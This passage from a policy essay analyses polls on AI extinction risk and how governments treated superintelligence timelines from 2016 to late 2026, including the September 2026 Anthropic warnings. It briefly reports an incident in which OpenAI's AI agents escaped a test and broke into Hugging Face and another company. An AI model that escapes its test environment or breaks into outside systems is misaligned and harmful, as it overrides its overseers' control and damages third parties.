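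| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Only 11% put uncontrollable superintelligence more than 20 years away, while 66% said it would never come. Telling people in the second group that experts have moved the date from 2060 to 2030 doesn't address their doubt, which is about whether it will come at all. This may be another reason dates have so little effect.

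The 66% includes people with different views, because the question combined superintelligence with loss of control. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 but thought people would keep control of it should have answered "never". AI researchers gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, and Fors Connolly and colleagues think their own question's wording about jobs may have encouraged scepticism in the same way. Only a quarter of the people they invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

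People who feared one harm from AI also tended to fear others. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. In one group, which made up 42% of the sample, about two thirds expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and about 70% expected mass unemployment and serious damage to democracy. In a more optimistic group of 47%, the figures were 11% for superintelligence, 21% for unemployment and 14% for democracy. This is the opposite of the pattern that would appear if fear of superintelligence displaced worries about jobs and democracy.

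Americans gave far earlier dates a year later. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, found that 49% expected AI at the level of human experts within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute calls the first group a majority, but 49% is just short of one. The poll also found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never exist or wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

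The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and released the results alongside its own statement calling for a ban, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before answering. They read that companies intended to build superhuman AI and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have led them to give earlier dates. But they did not simply accept this, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

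The gap between the two surveys is too large for national character to explain. The American poll came a year later, described the technology in detail, and asked about superintelligence without specifying that it would escape control. Still, it suggests that by late 2025 about half of Americans expected superhuman AI soon, at least when prompted.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees brought extinction into the news, and pollsters asked about it repeatedly. Newspapers reported the first results under headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) is less dramatic. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26%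 a moderate one. These groups form a majority only if they include the people who chose "moderate", a word that could mean anything from 5% to 50%.

Later that month, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March 2025, 18 months earlier, only 37% had told the pollster YouGov that they were concerned AI could end the human race. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from the intervening period in which about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Concern may well have risen, but we cannot tell from these figures by how much, because the pollsters asked different questions. It is easier to agree that something could "potentially threaten" survival than that it could end the human race.

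When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov poll in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but more were worried about what people would do with it. The public is therefore more worried about people misusing AI than about the argument for extinction that dominates the literature, in which a superintelligence pursues its own goals.

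Quinnipiac's polls also provide a rough check on the distraction hypothesis outside the laboratory. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). At the end of September, after weeks of news about extinction, the figure was 53%, a difference within the polls' margin of error. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because other events could have offset a fall caused by the extinction news, but it covers real news that people followed for weeks.

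Support for a pause depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A year before the warnings, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs.

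### Concern when asked and priority when voting

A person who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may not have thought about it that week. The autumn polls contain a great deal of evidence about how concerned people are when someone raises the subject, but much less about how high a priority it is for them, which depends on what they would give up for it.

In a poll published by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two goals, so the poll cannot show which they would put first. Most people want both,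 though, which counts against the idea that fear of losing control has replaced fear for jobs.

The poll found that people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60. Younger people have more years of life to lose if superintelligence arrives in mid-century, but they also have more of their careers ahead, so their answers don't show whether they were worried about extinction or about their jobs.

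People tend to rank AI low when pollsters ask them to compare it with other problems. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In the earlier Rethink Priorities tests, AI came last of about ten dangers when people said how much governments should prepare for each. Both results predate the warnings of September 2026, and the ranking may have changed since.

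The Politico poll weakly suggests that the gap has not closed. In it, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 48% supported a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not support a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause would fail, or that China would take the lead. Others may have expressed a fear that has little influence on their political choices.

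Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this gap matters because politicians respond most to the issues voters put first. When the public cares only mildly about an issue, lobbyists and officials are freer to decide it among themselves. On that view, a lawmaker could read that 73% of voters are concerned about human survival, agree with them, and still reasonably expect no penalty at the next election for doing nothing.

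AI became an election issue in 2026, largely because of data centres. Birnbaum described them as one of the most potent AI-related battles of the midterm elections. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

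## How governments used the label from 2016 to early 2026

An official who calls superintelligence a long-term concern may be acting on a forecast, or may want a respectable reason for a decision already made on other grounds, such as economic growth or competition with China. One way to tell is to ask whether a different forecast would have led to a different policy.

### The White House in 2016

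In October 2016, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council set out how the federal government should respond to AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report distinguished "narrow" AI, which does particular tasks such as translation, from "General AI", meaning AGI. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". After describing an intelligence explosion that might end in extinction, it concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

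They also gave a reason unrelated to timing. They thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The government could best prepare for speculative dangers by tackling the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while funding research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. They accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want it to be the main influence on policy.

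The forecast that superintelligence was far off influenced the policy, even though officials presented the policy as right no matter when superintelligence arrived. Their claim is plausible only if the arrival is distant. A government that expected superintelligence within five years would have had reason to inspect AI laboratories or restrict the riskiest experiments, which no privacy law would achieve.

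The forecast was also more confident than some of the evidence behind it. The report's cover letter called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, or by 2036. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere the officials cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who believes that would probably not call human-level AI by 2036 very unlikely. But the officials had reason to discount early dates, because AI researchers had often been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years.

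Obama held much the same view. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes an interview in which he said it was prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He reasoned that if it was three to five decades away, today's children or grandchildren would see it coming and work out what to do. This assumes they would have enough warning, a point Russell and Hanson later argued about.

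The officials had asked researchers what such a warning might look like. Suggested milestones included a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, and a single method that could handle many applications that had previously needed separate methods. Large language models have arguably passed the second milestone, since the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems, but robots remain far from the first.

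Economic growth was another motive. The officials expected AI to be a major source of it and wanted regulators to look for ways to lower costs that might slow innovation. Those aims would have favoured light regulation at almost any date. Even so, the forecast does not look like a pretext, because it matched what many experts told the White House, including AAAI, which wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. MIRI, a research institute already trying to prevent a disaster from superintelligence, called the report "very promising" because it recommended research on the long-term problem.

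### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made advanced AI seem much less remote. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities before and after the release, with 524 respondents in 2022 and another 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

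It is less clear that the officials expected more harm. In the main analysis, their predictions of how AI would affect jobs, democracy and other areas between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly. But this analysis counted "I don't know" as neutral. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated how those respondents would have answered, the 2023 group was significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, misinformation, democracy and the US economy. The share who thought AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 would be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

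Hatz and colleagues did not ask when superintelligence would arrive, so their survey cannot show whether officials wanted regulation because they thought superintelligence was closer. Some may have wanted it because they were hearing about AI more often. The increase in support was also mostly for regulation in general, as support for specific policies, such as stricter privacy rules or audits of hiring software, did not change significantly.

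The survey included an experiment on psychological distance. Before the question about 2100, a randomly chosen group read that some children born in their community today might still be alive that year. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This fits Menon and Zhang's finding that earlier dates for job losses did not generally make people more worried. But the prompt mentioned no danger, and some officials may have thought of how AI could benefit those children.

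### The Bletchley summit

In the autumn of 2023, Britain hosted governments and AI companies at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In a speech a week earlier, Rishi Sunak included loss of control to superintelligence among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in full, then said that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" the risk right now and that some experts thought it would never happen. This reassurance was consistent with hosting the summit, because governments can prepare for an unlikely risk without the public needing to worry about it.

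The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the resulting declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". According to the UK Government's summary, the signatories agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

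The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration gave no date for the risks. They called it "especially urgent" to understand them because AI was changing at a "rapid and uncertain rate". *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes this passage, notes that the declaration did not mention extinction or an AI takeover.

In 2016, American officials saw little need to act because they thought the risk was distant, whereas the governments at Bletchley decided to start work because they were uncertain about the pace of change. The Bletchley position is easier to defend because it does not depend on a correct forecast. It also let governments with very different expectations sign the same text, much as Stix and Maas had recommended. But the text was vague, and governments promised to deepen their understanding of the risk without committing to restrict the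 AI that might cause it.

### How the Lords treated two kinds of risk

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concluded that the government was paying too much attention to "a narrow view of AI safety" and too little to commercial opportunities and near-term risks. The committee, part of the upper chamber of the British Parliament, had heard 41 expert witnesses in an inquiry into how the technology might develop over the next three years.

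The committee considered catastrophic and existential risks separately, and recommended very different responses to them.

| | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage | A global threat to human life |
| Forecast | Not likely within three years, but possible | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |
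| Recommended response | Identify warning signs immediately and require safety tests for the riskiest models | Keep monitoring it, but do not let it distract from opportunities and more immediate risks |

A catastrophe might begin with someone using a model to help release a pathogen, or with the sudden failure of an AI system that helps run the power grid. The committee thought such events unlikely in the near future but still wanted action at once. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told members that AI catastrophes, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and wanted the government's new AI Safety Institute to address it as an immediate priority. It also thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be naive.

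Much of this reasoning also applies to existential risk, though the committee called concern about that risk "exaggerated". The committee worried that nobody would recognise the start of "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities", which is also how an intelligence explosion would begin. If experts do not know the warning signs of a smaller disaster, it is hard for them to be confident that a larger one is at least ten years away.

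Not all the witnesses supported that word. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell agreed that they were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but called them "a piece of the puzzle". He thought the systems of the time could not make and carry out the long-term plans needed to overcome human resistance, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

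The committee also cited surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%. If Toby Ord was right that such AI would have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the overall risk by 2035 would be at most about 2%, because the catastrophe might come later. A 98% chance of avoiding disaster can be called "highly likely", so the committee's forecast was reasonable on this evidence. But it does not follow that the concern was exaggerated, as the committee concluded. A 2% chance of killing all 67 million people in Britain means about 1.3 million expected deaths. Even if the true risk were a hundred times smaller, there would be about 13,000 expected deaths, well above the 1,000 at which the committee's definition of a catastrophe starts.

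The committee's economic argument did not depend on the forecast. The committee feared that without a change of strategy, Britain would miss the benefits of large language models, fall behind its competitors and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. Some of the evidence that existential risk was a distraction came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. But the committee also warned of regulatory capture and accused some technology companies of profiting from copyrighted work without permission.

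Lord Griffiths, a member of the committee, later recalled that its adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the start of the inquiry to look at the subject positively and not dwell on the negatives. Griffiths disagreed because he was very worried by some of the implications. His account suggests that the committee heard the case for optimism before it settled on a forecast. But Wooldridge may have given that advice because he already thought the danger was remote, in which case the forecast still mattered.

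### The objection to a three-year horizon

Griffiths was speaking on 21 November 2024, when the Lords debated the committee's findings. In the same debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made the most direct objection to the dates. He said he worried mainly that people would lose control of AI, rather than misuse it, and he found a three-year assurance unconvincing for "those of us who hope to live longer than three years".

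Strasburger noted that the committee had given existential risk only seven of the 259 paragraphs in its report. The committee had also hoped that concern would decline as people understood AI better, but he was not happy to rely on that. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who had compared precautions against unlikely disasters to fire insurance on a house.

Strasburger made the committee's horizon sound shorter than it was by leaving out its judgement about the next ten years. But most people hope to live longer than ten years too, so his objection still applied. More importantly, as Russell argued with his asteroid example, the right time to start work depends on how long the work will take. The inquiry chose three years as the period for studying language models, not as an estimate of how long it would take to make superintelligence safe.

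Other speakers drew different conclusions from similar forecasts. Lord Knight agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent, but thought the possibility still required regulation, because governments already impose safeguards in medicine and defence. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, said the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities, and noted that France had spent 60% more on AI than Britain since 2018. But she also cited the rapid progress of Chinese language models as a reason to set some safety requirements for the riskiest systems.

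The science minister, Lord Vallance, described existential risk as hotly debated and said officials would have to consider "in the long term" whether AI might cause what he called autonomous harm, and over what period. In the same speech, he promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most advanced models. The rules would focus on the systems "coming tomorrow", as the world moved towards the possibility of AGI. At least in this case, the long-term label did not prevent a government from promising to act on future AI.

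### Paris and New Delhi

Policymakers paid less attention to existential risk at the next major summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Brookings noted the shift from the 2023 and 2024 meetings, where they had discussed safety, and approved of it "for the time being" because it considered AGI remote and resources limited. This argument depends on how far away AGI is, and Brookings accepted that governments would eventually have to face the danger.

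Politicians at the Paris summit mostly based their arguments on economic growth. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His argument would also work if superintelligence were near, and expecting it soon might have made him even more anxious for the United States to build it before China did. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Britain complained that it contained too little about national security.

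The order of events also suggests that forecasts were not the main cause of the change. By early 2025, many researchers had shortened their timelines, and Amodei was giving some of the earliest dates. If forecasts had determined policy, governments should have paid more attention to the risk in Paris than at Bletchley. Some may not have believed the new forecasts, as Brookings did not, but disbelief can at most explain why their attention to the risk did not grow, not why it declined.

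Governments had also used the Bletchley summit to support a "state of the science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition, published shortly before India's summit that February, did not name a year in which people might lose control of AI. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities that would make this possible but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out not to work, while those that wait for stronger evidence may act too late. Like the Bletchley declaration, the report treated uncertainty about timing as a problem to plan for.

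India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and mostly emphasized spreading the benefits of AI, particularly to poorer countries. A government with that aim may give superintelligence a low priority whether it expects the technology in five years or fifty. By then the summits' titles no longer included the word "safety", but a title is weak evidence of when governments expect superintelligence to arrive.

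### The Lords' forecasts in late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. With about two months left, humanity has survived, and no known AI disaster in Britain has reached the scale that the committee called catastrophic. This is only weak evidence for the committee's view over a more pessimistic one. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at 10% over the decade, spread evenly, would also have given humanity a 97% chance of surviving the first three years.

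The committee's account of what AI could do has held up less well. It described AI agents that might move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. It cited research suggesting that these abilities did not yet exist, but added that sudden leaps were possible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The damage was far from catastrophic, but an ability the committee had listed as a possible cause of catastrophe had appeared within its three-year period.

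The ten-year forecast runs until early 2034 and could still prove correct, but the evidence for it has changed. In the surveys the committee cited, the estimated chance of human-level AI by 2035 was 10%. Shane Legg now puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. If the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is also 50%, and Ord's 20% still applies, the risk of an existential catastrophe by then could be as high as 10%, five times the earlier figure. The committee could still say that a catastrophe was highly likely not to happen, but ministers who accepted that estimate would have no good reason to call the concern exaggerated.

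## The warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's builders sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a much earlier date than the Lords committee had considered. Within days, American politicians from both parties were proposing investigations, a special session of Congress and a new federal agency. Three months later, Congress had still not passed a law on the most capable AI models.

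### What the insiders claimed

In that post, Coxon reported what other people believed and gave no probability. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Five days later, he told the BBC that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). This claim was bolder because it was his own forecast, though "near term" is vaguer than "the end of the decade".

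Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome could come "in the next few years", and that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, supported Coxon and saw a meaningful risk.

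These estimates are hard to compare without their time frames. In December 2024, Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Spread evenly, that is only about 3.5–7% per decade, though the total sounds at least as alarming as Hubinger's figure. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which is higher than either but has no time frame and does not specify extinction.

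Some people who build AI disagreed with the warnings. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin* reports that the BBC spoke to sceptics who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and that some of them responded with "Lol". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

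Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded an AI safety company, told the BBC that people had discussed the idea for years and that AI workers had not woken up the previous week thinking AI would kill everyone. His account is a good reason not to treat the warning as new, but it is compatible with Coxon's claim that many of his colleagues had been worried all along. A few interviews and Marks's impression of senior staff cannot show how common either view is, but an anonymous survey of the companies' employees could.

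Coxon's post had 150 million views after two days, according to Constantin, who cited Bloomberg, and 165 million after ten, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). These totals are a poor guide to how many American voters cared, because one person can account for several views, and 76% of the accounts in a sample of 3,500 that reposted the message, cited by Townhall, were foreign.

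Townhall's column, which is hostile to Anthropic, also suggested there was a coordinated campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and the first three accounts to promote him belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund linked to an Anthropic investor. The timing shows that Coxon had spoken to a journalist beforehand, as people who resign in protest often do, but it is much weaker evidence that he was acting for Anthropic. Coxon said the decision was his own, and that he left two months before he would have received his shares in the company.

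### What Congress had already proposed

Congress was working on AI safety before Coxon resigned. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would make the largest developers publish safety plans and undergo audits twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. The table shows the main proposals that followed. Most of the details come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, but those on the first bill come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

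| Made public | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Secure AI Development Act | Set up tests for the most advanced models before release, and a voluntary system for reporting incidents |
| 23 July | Frontier Act | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers of advanced AI keep a way to shut it down |
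| 3 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanently ban superintelligence |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |

Only the last of these came after Coxon's post, one day later. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for it. The ban best matches Coxon's warning, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced it five days before Coxon resigned. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that "match" human cognitive performance, so the ban would also cover AGI.

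AI company employees had also called for action before Coxon did. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown by a particular year. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

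OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was moving toward a similar view. He said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported both remarks on 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon's post.

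### The first days after the post

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aircraft. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for urgent talks with China, and Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a television audience, "This is scary stuff." *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals after years of limited action.

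Some of this activity had other causes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to Altman that week about the Hugging Face break-in, which a subcommittee led by Hawley was investigating. House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI, which two of them had already discussed with their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before. On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors, but the state legislature had already passed them.

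On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had only one working week left before it broke until after the November elections. Congress was already moving slowly on AI. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still revising a bill they had first introduced in November 2023. If another bill took as long, little time would remain before the end of the decade to set up an agency and train inspectors. Later in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

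### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage across the internet.

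That is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, but the 12 months end in September 2027, far sooner than Coxon's date. If no attack has happened by then, Amodei would not necessarily be wrong, because he was predicting what AI might be able to do.

He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
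- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. None of the steps would stop companies from training new models.

Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were so weak that studying them to make later AI safe would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thought even a year or two of extra work on much more informative models could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning resembles Hanson's case for waiting until researchers know more, but Amodei believed the time had come to act.

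Altman agreed the same day and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the essay but made no similar commitment. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

### The White House's reply

President Trump rejected the warning itself, not just its timing. Asked on 10 September about extinction, he said he had no such concerns and was worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express. Four days later, he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. Since he thinks the danger is invented, forecasts that it will arrive sooner are unlikely to change his mind.

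David Sacks replied differently, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) includes his full reply. He argued that because their companies led the field, they could slow down without new laws if their unreleased models frightened them. He suspected that their call for regulation was an attempt at regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

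OpenAI's pause showed that a company could act alone, as Sacks said. But he dismissed too quickly the concern about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Soon after the pledges, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. A company that slows down alone also cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same.

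On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord gave the warnings some official recognition, but it was voluntary and created no legal duty.

### From October to December

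In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. By late October, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

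*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating meanwhile. Under the draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and "imminent". The danger would also have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Safety campaigners objected that the bill was weaker than the Frontier Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

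Both bills use the word "imminent", which makes timing a legal question. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 would probably not make the risk imminent in 2027. Under either bill, officials would need evidence that a particular company or model was about to cause a disaster, and by then it might be too late to prevent it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects. Congress moved faster on data centres than on AI. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill whose provisions include protecting households from the electricity costs of data centres.

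The Frontier Act made less progress. In September, Obernolte told Saxena, for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without him. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, and so deal more directly with how an intelligence explosion might begin.

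On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for a federal law. It recommended mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Unlike the "imminent risk" tests, this wait would not require proof that the model was dangerous. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first and he believed AI could be built safely.

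Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's position but doubted that the required tests and assessments would have "teeth", since a company could follow the wording of the law and ignore its purpose. He also complained that Amodei never explained why he thought AI could be built safely.

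VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a shared limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people until companies prove that their safeguards work. Sacks replied that large laboratories could manage the costs of Amodei's plan, but businesses with many small custom models could not. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement".

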